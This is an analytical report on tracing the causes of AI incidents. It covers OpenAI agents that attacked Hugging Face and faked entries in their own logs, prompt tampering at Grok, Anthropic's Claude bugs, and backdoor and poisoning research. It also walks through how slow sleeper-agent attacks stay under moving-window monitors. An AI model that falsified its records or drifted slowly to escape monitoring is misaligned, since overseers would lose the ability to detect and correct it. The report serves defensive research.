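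The transcripts have weaknesses too. Some agents researched ways to falsify their records, and about 7% of the transcripts that the investigators evaluated contained entries the agents had successfully faked, making it appear that they had run a different command. The investigators found the faking small in scale, and it doesn't threaten the attribution to OpenAI, which also rests on Hugging Face's records. But an investigator can't assume that an agent's own log is accurate. There was also so much text that the investigators had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which they described as often unreliable.

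Researchers have also questioned how far back the activity goes. OpenAI's August report described an agent that used an exposed Hugging Face credential on 13 May to look for a missing file. In September, CNA's *OpenAI's rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses* (2026) reported researchers' claims that OpenAI's agents had done more in May. According to *再添新线索：OpenAI失控智能体5月就已劫持Hugging Face用户账户* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, independent researcher Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller found that agents had taken over two user accounts as early as 13 May and used them to send malformed files to Hugging Face's servers. The researchers thought this looked like a search for a way in, but had no evidence that it succeeded.

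Neither they nor OpenAI found that the probing was part of the July attack. OpenAI replied that it had disclosed the 13 May event in August and had told Hugging Face privately about the related activity. Wiedermann-Moeller argues that OpenAI could have prevented the July attack by noticing the behaviour in May. But earlier detection might not have been enough, because OpenAI noticed similar behaviour in late May and June and let the work continue.

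### Two episodes of xAI's Grok

Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, answers questions in public on the social network X. For a few hours on 14 May 2025, it kept bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa when people asked about other things. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025) gives the example of a question about a baseball player's statistics. Users noticed at once because the answers were public.

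People had reason to suspect that somebody at xAI had arranged for Grok to raise the topic, since Musk had made similar accusations against South Africa's leaders. Some people asked Grok. It told one user that its creators had instructed it to address the subject, SpaceDaily reports, but told CNBC that nobody had programmed it to promote such ideas, according to eWeek. The first answer turned out to be closer to xAI's explanation, but nobody could have known that from the answers alone, because a chatbot can describe its own instructions confidently even when the description is false.

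xAI published its explanation on the evening of 15 May, less than two days after the trouble began. It said that someone had made an "unauthorized modification" to Grok's prompt, its standing instructions, at about 3:15 in the morning on 14 May. The change told Grok to give a particular response on a political topic. Whoever made it had got round the company's review process for prompt changes, according to the statement quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025).

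Such a precise time suggests that xAI had a log of changes to the prompt, but it didn't publish that log. It did publish Grok's prompts, so outsiders can read the current instructions but can't check who edited them on 14 May. Gizmodo called the person's identity "a real mystery". xAI promised new checks on its employees, so it presumably believed that one of them was responsible.

Even if the statement is accurate, it establishes only that the change was unauthorised. An employee with a political aim, an employee who thought the boss would approve and an outsider with a stolen login could all have made the same edit. xAI had also blamed an unauthorised change for an incident in February (The Decoder, 2025). Around the time of the May episode, Grok questioned the historical consensus on how many people died in the Holocaust, and xAI hadn't clarified whether the same edit was the cause. A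 company that has found one bad change may be tempted to blame it for all the odd behaviour from that week.

In July 2025 Grok posted antisemitic messages and praised Hitler, and users again noticed first. Musk first said the chatbot had been too eager to please and too easily manipulated, which put part of the blame on the users provoking it. About four days after the posts, xAI blamed a faulty update to code that ran upstream of the language model. By its account, old code was active for about 16 hours and made Grok prone to echoing users' posts, including extremist ones. Both explanations could be true, because a fault can make a system easier to manipulate. xAI's statement doesn't show how many of the worst posts came from users knowingly exploiting the weakness.

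### Three bugs in Claude

In early August 2025, some users of Anthropic's Claude models complained that the answers had got worse. Anthropic couldn't at first distinguish these complaints from the normal variation in user feedback. By late August the complaints were frequent and persistent enough for it to open an investigation, which it describes in *A postmortem of three recent issues*.

Users suspected Anthropic itself of lowering quality on purpose. Willison (2025), in *Anthropic status*, notes that the company addressed the accusations directly. Its postmortem denies ever reducing quality because of demand, the time of day or the load on its servers. It blames three separate bugs that overlapped in time:

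- From 5 August, some requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for much longer inputs. This affected about 0.8% of requests to that model at first, and 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August.
- From 25 August, a misconfiguration occasionally made the models produce wildly unlikely text, such as Thai characters in an answer to an English question.
- Another deployment at about the same time exposed an error in a compiler, the software that translates a program into instructions for a chip. As a result, the system sometimes dropped the most probable next word from consideration.

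The first bug spread on 29 August, when a change to how engineers distributed traffic between servers sent many more requests to the wrong ones. Complaints rose sharply the same day, but staff didn't immediately connect them with a change that seemed routine. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message go to the wrong type of server. Their follow-up messages tended to go to the same wrong server, so some users had a bad experience for a long time while others noticed nothing.

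The compiler error was harder to diagnose. Engineers had noticed in December 2024 that the most probable word sometimes went missing, and had added a workaround. In August 2025 they removed the workaround because they believed they had fixed the cause. But it had also been hiding a second error, in a shortcut for finding the most probable words quickly. That error appeared only under certain conditions, which could depend on which operations ran before it or whether debugging tools were on, so the same prompt could work once and fail the next time. A planted backdoor with an obscure trigger could look much the same from the outside.

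Anthropic gives several reasons it took so long to find the bugs. Its evaluations missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy rules limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong, unless users had submitted them as feedback. The bugs also caused different symptoms on different hardware, so the complaints didn't point to a single cause.

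A fault that affects a small share of requests is difficult to detect even with a good test. Suppose that Claude normally fails 10% of the tasks in a benchmark, and that a misrouted request fails twice as often. If 0.8% of requests are misrouted, the failure rate rises to only 10.08%. The standard error of a measured failure rate near 10% is about 0.3/√n, where n is the number of tasks. For the increase to be twice the standard error, the benchmark would need more than 560,000 tasks. If 16% of requests were misrouted, the failure rate would rise to 11.6%, and about 1,400 tasks would be enough. Even the larger benchmark would not detect the fault if it ran only on unaffected servers. Anthropic has since said that it will run quality evaluations continuously on the systems customers use.

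The engineers identified causes by linking symptoms to particular deployments, reproducing errors where they could, and undoing the changes. They confirmed that the compiler error affected Claude Haiku 3.5. For Opus 3 they relied on user reports consistent with the error, and for Sonnet 4 they couldn't reproduce it but reversed the change as a precaution. On 12 September, 38 days after the first bug appeared, Anthropic's public incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), recorded that the company had found the root causes.

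### Which records settled the cause

| Case | Who or what noticed first | First suspicion | Evidence for the explanation | Time to explanation | Still open |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | Cloud firewall | Misconfiguration or break-in | Firewall times matched with tool calls in training logs | Not stated | Why the agent did it |
| Hugging Face | AI-assisted monitoring | Unknown attacker using AI agents | Credentials, server name and storage account known to both companies | 9 days after entry into production | Motive; extent of earlier activity |
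| Grok, May 2025 | Users | Deliberate change at xAI | xAI's statement about a prompt edit | Under 2 days | Who made the edit, and why |
| Grok, July 2025 | Users | Manipulation by users | xAI's statement about a code update | About 4 days | How far users exploited it |
| Claude | Users | Deliberate cut in quality | Deployment history, reversed changes, some reproduced errors | 38 days after the first bug | Whether the compiler error affected Sonnet 4 |

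In the ROME and Hugging Face cases, investigators made progress by matching two sets of records from different systems. In the ROME case, the firewall's record of suspicious traffic looked like a break-in until the team compared it with the training logs. Hugging Face had evidence that pointed to OpenAI, but needed OpenAI's account to understand it. Security teams can't count on that kind of help, because most companies that operate AI agents don't publish what they find, and an ordinary victim wouldn't know whom to ask.

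A list of recent changes was useful but didn't always lead investigators quickly to the cause. xAI could date the May edit to the minute, and that one edit had affected answers all over X. Anthropic also knew when it had deployed its changes, but it took weeks to work out which change had caused which symptoms.

Finding the change that caused a problem doesn't show whether anyone intended harm. If an employee had adjusted Anthropic's traffic on 29 August to damage the service, the misrouted requests, the complaints and the successful repair would all have looked the same. Anthropic's explanation is much more likely because companies adjust traffic all the time and sabotage is rare, but the technical evidence adds little to that conclusion. To investigate intent, someone would have to find out who made the change, what they knew and whether they had approval.

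Outsiders can check little of this, since most of the explanations come from companies with a stake in them. Blaming a rogue employee is less embarrassing for xAI than blaming company policy, and a bug is less embarrassing for Anthropic than secretly cutting computing costs. Both explanations may still be true, but the companies' interests are a reason to want evidence beyond their statements.

The Hugging Face case has the best outside evidence, but the companies' accounts weren't fully independent of each other. OpenAI contributed to Hugging Face's timeline, according to Fortune (2026). It also had the right to redact non-public information from the report by Wijk and colleagues, who say that nothing important to their conclusions was removed without a note. Their remit excluded the May events and OpenAI's own handling of the incident. Other researchers reconstructed some of the agents'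 activity entirely from public traces, in Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face*.

These cases don't show that outside attackers are rarely to blame, because they include only incidents that somebody noticed and a company then chose, or felt obliged, to explain. They would not include a successful poisoning attack that nobody noticed. Some incidents nearly did go unnoticed. 凤凰网 reports that, according to sources, OpenAI's staff learned of their agents' harmful activity on RubyGems, a site that distributes software packages, only after an outside group had found it. Missing records can also make a reported incident look smaller than it was. Dubach points out in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that finding no bulk copying in the reviewed logs doesn't establish that nothing left the system.

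According to The Decoder, METR has since advised that independent investigators would need complete transcripts, interviews with staff, and the ability to run the models themselves and try to reproduce the behaviour in order to establish a cause. They would also need to search the training data for similar incidents. For a deeper investigation, METR suggests retraining a model without part of its data to see whether the behaviour changes. A similar experiment could test Alibaba's explanation of ROME by repeating the reinforcement learning with tasks that the team had checked for hidden instructions. If the agent still opened tunnels and mined cryptocurrency, text planted by an outsider would be a much less likely cause.

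## Why is it hard to tell from a model's behaviour what changed it?

Anthropic's engineers repaired Claude in 2025 by undoing changes to the software around the model. That software was ordinary code, so they could compare two versions and read the difference. The model itself has no lines of code to compare, because its behaviour comes from billions of learned numbers, called parameters, that no programmer wrote.

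At each training step, software measures how far the model's output is from the example it should learn, then slightly adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to reduce the error. Because this can change any of the parameters, training on Python examples can alter some that also affect medical advice. A security team can subtract the old parameters from the new ones, Δ = θ_new − θ_old, where θ is the full list of parameters. The difference shows that the model has changed, but it consists of billions of numbers, and no single one corresponds to a change in behaviour such as giving worse financial advice. Researchers can partly interpret a model's internal activity, but developers still mostly find out what training did by asking the model questions.

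### Narrow training, broad misbehaviour

Fine-tuning a finished model on one subject can change its behaviour on others, though developers often expect little to change elsewhere. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues found this effect in OpenAI's GPT-4o after fine-tuning it on examples that always answered coding requests with insecure code, which the user hadn't asked for and the answer didn't warn about. According to *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026), the model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

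Some of the datasets that have this effect contain nothing worse than errors. *Concept Influence* (2026) used four datasets that induce traits such as sycophancy, one of which consisted of mistakes in maths problems. The effect can also be large. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026), three models fine-tuned on medical, financial or sports data gave misaligned answers 27% to 35% of the time when asked about other subjects.

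Suppose a company's fine-tuned coding assistant starts recommending violence. A contractor may have filled the training set with insecure code snippets from old tutorials, or a saboteur may have assembled the same snippets on purpose. If the two training sets are identical, the resulting models will also be the same, apart from random variation in training, so testing the model cannot show whether the cause was sabotage or carelessness.

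The apparent intent in the training text affects how broadly a model misbehaves. Betley's group also trained a model on insecure code that users had requested for educational purposes, and found no broad misbehaviour in their tests. But that result depended on the wording of the examples, which a saboteur can choose.

Anyone reading the assistant's answers would soon notice that it was recommending violence. The change is harder to spot when only some of the training examples are bad. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on a mixture of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. Even when 90% of the mixture was insecure code, the model gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of the standard test questions. But when they told it to format its answers as a Python string, even a model trained with only 20% insecure code gave misaligned answers 22.3% of the time. In another experiment,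 a fifth of the training examples were fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were normal recipes without fish. The model gave no misaligned answers to a user who was bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers to a user who was bored on a fishing trip were misaligned.

This looks like a backdoor triggered by fishing, but it could also arise by accident, because the trigger is whatever the bad examples happened to have in common. Finding a trigger is therefore weaker evidence of an attacker than it seems.

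The standard questions can also miss changes that need no trigger. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, fine-tuned eight downloadable models on 13 datasets and measured eight kinds of bad behaviour separately. They expressed each change as a fraction of the room the model had left to get worse:

shift = (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

After training on insecure code, the models averaged 0.00 on the standard questions, while discrimination rose by 0.18 on this scale. Models also differed greatly in susceptibility, with average shifts across all datasets and behaviours ranging from 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B to 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B. A large change in behaviour therefore doesn't imply a large or deliberate change in the data. Part of Ministral's shift may not be misalignment, because the model also lost nearly seven percentage points on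 tests of ability.

### Traits hidden in harmless data

Someone who reads the insecure code can at least see that it is insecure. In subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025, reading the training data reveals nothing. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the experiment in these steps:

1. Instruct a "teacher" model to love a particular animal, such as cats.
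2. Ask it to continue sequences of three-digit numbers.
3. Discard every answer that contains anything except numbers and separators, and keep 10,000 examples.
4. Fine-tune a "student", a fresh copy of the same model, on these examples.
5. Ask the student 50 questions about its favourite animal, 100 times each.

After training on the teacher's numbers, the student often names the teacher's animal. In one of Nief and colleagues' experiments, 97.9% of the student's answers mentioned wolves, up from a baseline of 8.9%. Cloud and colleagues had also transmitted misalignment this way, using other kinds of data. They proved that if teacher and student start from the same parameters, one sufficiently small training step on anything the teacher writes moves the student's parameters towards the teacher's. So the numbers don't need to encode anything about animals that a person could recognise.

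A filter that searches the data for the trait finds nothing to remove. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026) reports the same effect with ordinary prose. Training a student model on paraphrases written by a teacher model that preferred dolphins raised the student's preference for dolphins by about 19 percentage points when the text was unrelated to dolphins, and by 18 points when the text contradicted that preference.

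Questioning the finished model might reveal the trait, but a team could miss it just because its test instructions differ from those used in training. The wolf-loving student was trained under standing instructions that called it ChatGPT. When the researchers tested it under instructions that called it Qwen, the share of answers mentioning wolves fell to 0.9%.

Researchers still dispute how much this matters outside the laboratory. Nief and colleagues found that the effect disappeared when they adjusted all the model's parameters instead of using LoRA, a common method that trains a small add-on and needs less computing power. They consider subliminal learning too fragile to be a dependable way to pass on behaviour. Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Defence against the dark arts of distillation*, call it a general phenomenon after transmitting animal preferences through eight further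 tasks, including lists of names and summaries of news stories. But all their experiments used LoRA, so they don't show whether the effect persists when all the parameters are adjusted. Cloud and colleagues provide better evidence that the effect isn't confined to a few small models. They found it reliably in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, but they used OpenAI's fine-tuning service, whose method is not public. The teacher and student usually have to share a base model, as they commonly do when a company trains a new model on the output of an older one.

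### A few hundred poisoned documents

An attacker may prefer a model that behaves normally almost all the time. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (October 2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues measured how much planted text a backdoor needs. They trained 72 models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. They chose a harmless backdoor, in which a trigger phrase made the model produce gibberish.

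Poisoning the training data with 100 documents failed, but 250 worked at every model size, even though the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest models, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text, about a sixth of the share that Vassilev estimated could induce failures. Earlier work had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the data, which would make larger models harder to poison, but these results suggest that the number of documents matters far more.

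A monitor would see a normal model until the trigger appeared. When the researchers planted backdoors during fine-tuning, scores on standard tests barely changed. Phrases that closely resembled the trigger rarely set off the behaviour, so an investigator is unlikely to find the trigger by trying similar phrases. One of the study's backdoors made the model switch from English to German, which a user could easily mistake for a fault like the one that put Thai characters in Claude's answers.

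The study did not test whether these backdoors survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant, and further training on clean text weakened them. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026), a backdoor planted by poisoning 0.1% of the training text survived every later stage. With the more effective trigger, a 4-billion-parameter agent ran the attacker's command about 92% of the time. With a less effective trigger the rate was 10%, and it fell to 1.4% when the researchers cut the poison to 2,500 documents. So 250 documents can plant a backdoor, but it may not work reliably in a finished agent.

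### The same request gives different results

In each of these experiments, researchers asked a model the same questions many times because its answers vary. Models normally choose each word partly at random. Developers can reduce the variation by setting a control called temperature to zero, which makes the model always pick the most probable word. Results still vary because computers round numbers slightly differently depending on the hardware and on which requests they process together. With an agent, one different word can lead to a different command, which returns a different result for the agent to act on.

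In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) collected 60,000 agent runs on a benchmark of 500 real software problems. They ran each configuration ten times, and its score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on which run they counted. Runs often diverged within the first few per cent of the text and then tried different solutions. Setting the temperature to zero didn't remove the variation. In *WatchPoint* (2026), the same coding model was run twice at temperature zero, and 113 of 980 tasks passed in one run and failed in the other.

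Suppose an agent succeeds at a task 70% of the time. A team runs the task 20 times before an update and 20 times after it, and the update changes nothing. The number of successes in 20 runs has a standard deviation of √(20 × 0.7 × 0.3), or 2.05. The difference between the two sets of runs has a standard deviation √2 times as large, 2.90 successes, which is 14.5 percentage points. The binomial distribution gives the exact chance of each apparent fall:

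| Apparent fall in success | Chance with no real change |
|---|---|
| 15 points or more | 19% |
| 20 points or more | 11% |
| 25 points or more | 6% |
| 30 points or more | 3% |
| 35 points or more | 1% |

About one in nine harmless updates would be followed by a fall at least as large as the one from 14 successes to 10. A team that tracked 50 such tasks would expect five or six falls of 20 percentage points or more after each harmless update. With a threshold of 35 points, the team would still have a 45% chance of at least one false alarm per update if the task results were independent.

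Raising the threshold means missing real changes. If the team investigates only falls of at least 30 points, and the update really does reduce the success rate from 70% to 50%, it will notice only 31% of the time. The better solution is more runs. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026), in *Identical Runs, Different Results*, use a standard approximation for the number needed on each side of a comparison:

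runs = 16 × (standard deviation)² / (difference)²

For a task with a 70% success rate, the variance of a single run is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. Detecting a 20-point fall therefore takes about 84 runs before the update and 84 after it, and detecting a 10-point fall takes about 336 of each. These numbers of runs give an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size, and a 5% chance of a false alarm if there is no difference. Few teams will pay for that many runs on every task after every update. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka ran their own agents 584 times on one machine-learning task. A larger model was clearly better on average, but a comparison of one run of each model would have put the smaller one ahead 28% of the time.

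Running a test more times measures a model's behaviour more precisely, but only under the conditions tested. A backdoored model would pass 84 runs as easily as 20 if none of them contained its trigger.

### How far training records help

Developers can avoid much of this difficulty because they hold the training records and don't have to work out the cause from the model's answers alone. If a model went wrong after fine-tuning on 6,000 examples, and nothing else changed, the cause is among those examples. The developer can narrow it down by retraining without some of them.

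Tracing a behaviour to particular training examples works to some extent for emergent misalignment. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model on 5,900 pieces of bad career advice, which made about 45% of its answers misaligned. They estimated how much each example contributed by checking whether training on it changed the parameters in the same direction as training on misaligned answers would. When they removed the most influential fifth of the examples and retrained the model, the share of misaligned answers fell to about 40%. Removing the least influential fifth raised it to almost 55%, while removing a random fifth made little difference.

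The method therefore identifies examples that matter, but not a small group whose removal would fix the model. The most influential examples also varied between models. The researchers knew from the start that all the advice was bad, but in ordinary training data nobody knows in advance which examples are responsible. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) points out that without this knowledge, nobody can measure how well such methods work.

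We also can't tell from the scores why an example was in the data, although the choice of examples might be a clue. Training on one selection of 5% of the bad advice produced a misalignment rate of up to 60%, while another selection produced only 20%. A dataset made up almost entirely of the most damaging examples would be a little suspicious, but the person who compiled it might have had a bad source.

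With subliminal learning, reading the training examples wouldn't help the developer, because they are 10,000 lines of numbers. A record of which model produced them would be much more useful, since the developer could then test that model for unwanted traits. Egan and colleagues found another method, which doesn't require knowing the trait in advance. They fine-tuned copies of one model on different datasets from the same teacher and compared the resulting parameter changes. The changes needed for a particular task varied between datasets, while the changes associated with the trait were much the same. To find the most consistent change, they calculated S⁻¹Δ̄, where Δ̄ is the average change and S measures how much the changes vary between datasets. When they greatly exaggerated this change, the model began mentioning the teacher's animal in answer to unrelated questions.

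This is direct evidence that parameters can reveal a cause that isn't visible in the data. But the method requires several datasets from the same teacher, and the researchers tested it only on animal preferences in one 7-billion-parameter model. The calculation also returns a direction even when there is no hidden trait, so a person has to interpret the result.

Records are least useful against poisoned documents before anyone discovers the trigger. The largest models in Souly and colleagues' study trained on 260 billion tokens (words or parts of words). If the clean documents were as long as the poisoned ones, the 250 poisoned documents would be hidden among about 155 million. Once the developer knows the trigger, a text search may find them in minutes. They could be better evidence of intent than anything in the model's behaviour, because hundreds of documents pairing the same odd phrase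 with the same bad result are unlikely to be a coincidence. But a broken website template can also repeat junk across hundreds of pages, so the developer would want to know who published them.

A company that rents a model has none of these records. It may have logs of what its own agent did, but *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) explains that logs show which memories and tools an agent used when its behaviour changed, but not which of them caused the change. For example, a military planning agent might reorder its priorities because it received new intelligence or because it misread the commander's intent, and the new list would look the same either way. To find the cause, a tester can alter one stored memory at a time and rerun the task with everything else fixed. This works best if the agent's software labelled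 each memory with its source when saving it, which few deployed systems do.

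## Can a monitor adapt to a learning system without also adapting to an attacker?

Updating a monitor's baseline as a system learns avoids false alarms, but it also lets a patient attacker shift what counts as normal. Researchers studied such attacks on simple network detectors in the 2000s, and recent work has found the same weakness in monitors for groups of AI agents.

### How a control chart works

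The engineer Walter Shewhart set out the control chart in a 1931 book on quality in manufacturing. It tracks one number, S, such as the width of each bolt that leaves a machine:

1. Choose a reference window, a run of past steps when the process seemed to be working normally.
2. Calculate the mean of S over the window, μ, and its standard deviation, σ.
3. Choose a multiple k, often 3.
4. Raise an alarm whenever a new value of S is below μ − kσ or above μ + kσ.

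This is close to the test Denning proposed for intrusion detection. If the values of S are independent and normally distributed, and the window is long, a 3σ chart gives a false alarm on about 0.27% of steps, or about four a day with one reading per minute. The rate is 4.6% at 2σ and below one in a million at 5σ, but with a wider limit, larger changes also go undetected.

The choice of window matters most for a learning system. A fixed window always uses the same early steps, so the limits never change. A moving window uses the most recent w steps. If w is 200, the chart compares step 1,000 with steps 800 to 999, and step 1,001 with steps 801 to 1,000.

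### Five agents that learn from one another

In *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems*, Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt (2026) tried both kinds of window on a simulated group of five AI agents. Each agent used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, and had a memory of questions and answers. Of the 50 questions, 40 had fixed answers. The answers to the other 10 had a 4% chance of changing at each step, much as the answer to a question about the weather changes.

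Each agent started with a different share of the answers and received updates only for its own share. To learn the rest, it picked another agent at every step, asked it five questions and stored the replies. The agents had to keep replacing old answers to stay accurate. In a version where they kept the first answer they learned, their accuracy on the changing questions fell to about 20%, no better than chance.

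The monitor had access only to the agents' answers. It sent questions to every agent, and an embedding model turned each answer into a list of numbers, so that answers with similar meanings had similar lists. The software then measured how far apart the answers were, both between agents and between steps, and used these distances to calculate S, the whole group's position on a line at each step.

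Helm and colleagues first ran the group without an attacker and set fixed limits using steps 100 to 300. As the agents kept learning, S drifted below the mean and repeatedly crossed the lower limit, so the fixed chart flagged legitimate learning. When they used a moving window of 200 steps instead, S stayed mostly within the limits.

They then made one of the five a sleeper agent, which behaves normally until a set time. At step 400 it began answering some of the other agents' questions with a fixed, irrelevant phrase, and eventually did so 75% of the time. The other agents could store the phrase as an answer and pass it on. When the sleeper agent took 10 steps to reach the 75% rate, S jumped and the moving chart raised several alarms in a row. When it took 800 steps, the limits rose along with S, which mostly stayed inside them. The other agents' accuracy dropped sharply and then partly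 recovered in the fast attack, but declined gradually and didn't recover in the slow one.

To check that these runs weren't flukes, Helm and colleagues ran 100 replications each of no attack, a fast attack that built up over 100 steps and a slow one that built up over 800. Calling the language model for every run would have cost too much, so they used a simple program in its place. The program returned the stored answer to a question if it found one and otherwise said it didn't know. When it retrieved the planted phrase, it repeated it 80% of the time, about as often as the real model had. Groups using the program drifted in similar ways to groups using the model and had nearly identical accuracy.

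The fast attack produced clear bursts of alarms at 2σ, 3σ and 5σ. The slow attack produced fewer at every setting, and at 5σ it was nearly indistinguishable from no attack. A small difference in alarm rates at 2σ or 3σ would be easier to see across 100 replications than in practice, where a company has one system and no attack-free copy for comparison.

### Why a slow attack stays within the limits

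Helm and colleagues prove a lemma about how long a moving chart has to catch a lasting change. Suppose that the values of S are independent and have the same distribution until step t\*, when they all shift by an amount δ and stay there. If α is the chart's ordinary false-alarm rate, then

P(alarm at step t) = α for every t ≥ t\* + w.

By then, the new value and every value in the window contain the same shift. The shift cancels out when the chart subtracts the window's mean, so the chart treats the changed system as normal. A chart with a one-week window would have stopped reacting to each of Claude's 2025 faults a week after the fault stopped getting worse, before Anthropic had found the causes.

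An attacker can avoid even this brief exposure by changing S gradually. Suppose that S rises by 0.005σ at each step and that the window covers 200 steps. The values in the window are on average 100.5 steps old, so the newest value is typically 100.5 × 0.005σ, or about 0.5σ, above their mean. This is well inside a 3σ limit, but after 2,000 steps S has risen by 10σ.

With normally distributed noise, the moving chart would raise about ten alarms over those 2,000 steps, compared with about six in a system that wasn't changing. An unchanging system would also produce ten or more alarms about one time in ten, so the count is weak evidence of any change. Benign drift at the same speed would produce the same pattern of alarms, so the count isn't evidence of an attack. By the end, a fixed chart would raise an alarm at nearly every step, whether the cause was an attack or benign drift.

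The main theorem in the paper generalises this example. Let δ now be the distance the attacker wants to move the system, and η the risk of falling short that he will accept. If δ is below a certain ceiling and he controls enough sleeper agents, he can spread his false answers over L windows so that

- P(the system has moved by more than δ at the end) ≥ 1 − η, and
- P(alarm at step t) ≤ α + ε at every step along the way, where ε shrinks to zero as L grows.

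The proof keeps the expected number of false answers constant and spreads them over a longer time. At each step, a sleeper agent gives a false answer with probability p = 2δ/(C₁Lw), where C₁ measures how strongly each false answer moves the system. Over all Lw steps, each sleeper agent gives an expected 2δ/C₁ false answers, for any L. The total movement therefore stays large while the movement within any single window becomes too small to affect the alarm rate.

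Helm and colleagues then state a learning-security trade-off with two requirements. A monitor has adaptivity if legitimate change in the environment doesn't increase its false alarms, and it has security if it detects hostile drift. They prove that a moving window fails on security, because of the theorem on undetected attacks. A fixed window fails on adaptivity because a lasting legitimate shift of more than kσ keeps setting off alarms. (They put the chance of an alarm at each step close to 1. With normal noise, it is only slightly above one half if the shift barely exceeds kσ, but the alarms still come quickly.)

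The theorem also states that a moving window achieves adaptivity, but the proof doesn't establish this. The claim can hold only for gradual change. By the same logic as the lemma, a sudden legitimate change, such as an approved move to a new model, can set off alarms for up to w steps.

The paper goes further and conjectures that no monitoring procedure can meet both requirements against every attacker, but nobody has proved this.

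### How far the result applies

The theorem on undetected attacks assumes that without an attack, the values of S are independent and keep the same distribution. In the simulation, S drifted even when nobody was attacking, so the assumption fails there. Strictly, the theorem covers only a steady system, where a team wouldn't need a moving window. Helm and colleagues acknowledge this and expect to be able to relax the assumption. A slow attack is probably easier to hide in a system that is already drifting, but the theorem doesn't show this.

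The theorem also assumes, less obviously, that false answers keep their effect. The expected movement depends on how many false answers the sleeper agents have given, however long ago. But agents that prefer recent information replace old answers, as the agents in the simulation did. If the effect of a false answer fades, an attacker who goes too slowly loses the effect of old answers as fast as he adds new ones. He has to act quickly enough to outpace the fading but slowly enough to stay within the limits, and in some systems no speed will do both. Helm and colleagues state the assumption as a condition rather than deriving it from how their agents behave.

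The theorem also requires a minimum number of sleeper agents, (2σₐ²/δ²) ln(2/η), where σₐ measures the randomness in how far the system moves. The simulation used one sleeper agent, which may be too few for the theorem to apply. The simulated slow attack still went largely undetected, so the simulation is evidence of the weakness separate from the theorem.

Five agents that look up answers are a poor model of a company's assistants, which plan, use tools and work on different tasks. Helm and colleagues addressed only the size of the group, by running the proxy with up to 100,000 agents. In the largest group, where each agent was in contact with about 1,000 others, 100 sleeper agents (only 0.1% of the group) planted their phrase in the memories of 57% of the other agents. That figure includes every agent with the phrase anywhere in its memory, even if it rarely repeated it. The alarm went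 off 0.65 times as often as in matched runs without an attack.

When there were 50 questions instead of 500, a single sleeper agent contaminated all the other agents, but in groups of 1,000 or more it also raised the alarm rate by a factor of 1.4 to 1.8. Even that increase would be hard to interpret without a matched run for comparison.

The monitor in the paper also couldn't run live in its current form, because it calculated all the positions together, so S at one step depended on answers from later steps. A live version would have to fix its measurements using an early reference period, and an attacker already active during that period could distort them.

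The experiments also don't show that a fixed chart would usefully detect an attack, because Helm and colleagues ran their sleeper agents only against moving charts. A fixed chart detects change, whether hostile or not. Once benign drift has taken S well outside the limits, the chart raises an alarm at every step, so an attack that starts later triggers no additional alarm. An attack that pushed S the other way could even bring it back within the limits.

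The conjecture about all monitors is easiest to defend when an attack and benign drift produce exactly the same records, because any rule that uses only those records must treat the two alike. But a monitor may have other records. In the simulation, anyone who read the agents' answers would have noticed the same irrelevant phrase in reply to unrelated questions. The chart did not detect it because it condensed all the answers into one number. A real attacker would choose a plausible falsehood, which the chart could not detect and readers could easily miss, though they would have some chance of noticing it. Helm and colleagues expect the trade-off to persist when a monitor also has access to tool calls, changes to memory or a model's internal activity, but they call this an open question.

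### Older attacks on detectors that retrain

Slow poisoning has already worked against detectors much simpler than an AI agent. Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2008), in *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA*, studied a detector for a backbone network, which carries internet traffic between cities. The detector learned the usual pattern of traffic across the network's links and flagged large departures from it, such as a flood of traffic meant to overwhelm a target. Before flooding a route, the attacker sent junk traffic along it. The detector learned that traffic on that route varied a lot, so the flood looked less unusual.

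Using measurements from Abilene, a US research network, the team found that the detector normally missed 4% of floods. After a week of junk that added an average of 10% to the traffic on the route, it missed 24%. The attacker could also start with less junk and build up slowly while the detector retrained every week, a strategy the team called "boiling frog". Increasing the volume 5% a week for three weeks gave him a 50% chance of escaping detection. *Stealthy poisoning attacks on PCA-based anomaly detectors*, from the same group, reports that spreading the poisoning over several retraining periods takes far less junk traffic and only moderately more time.

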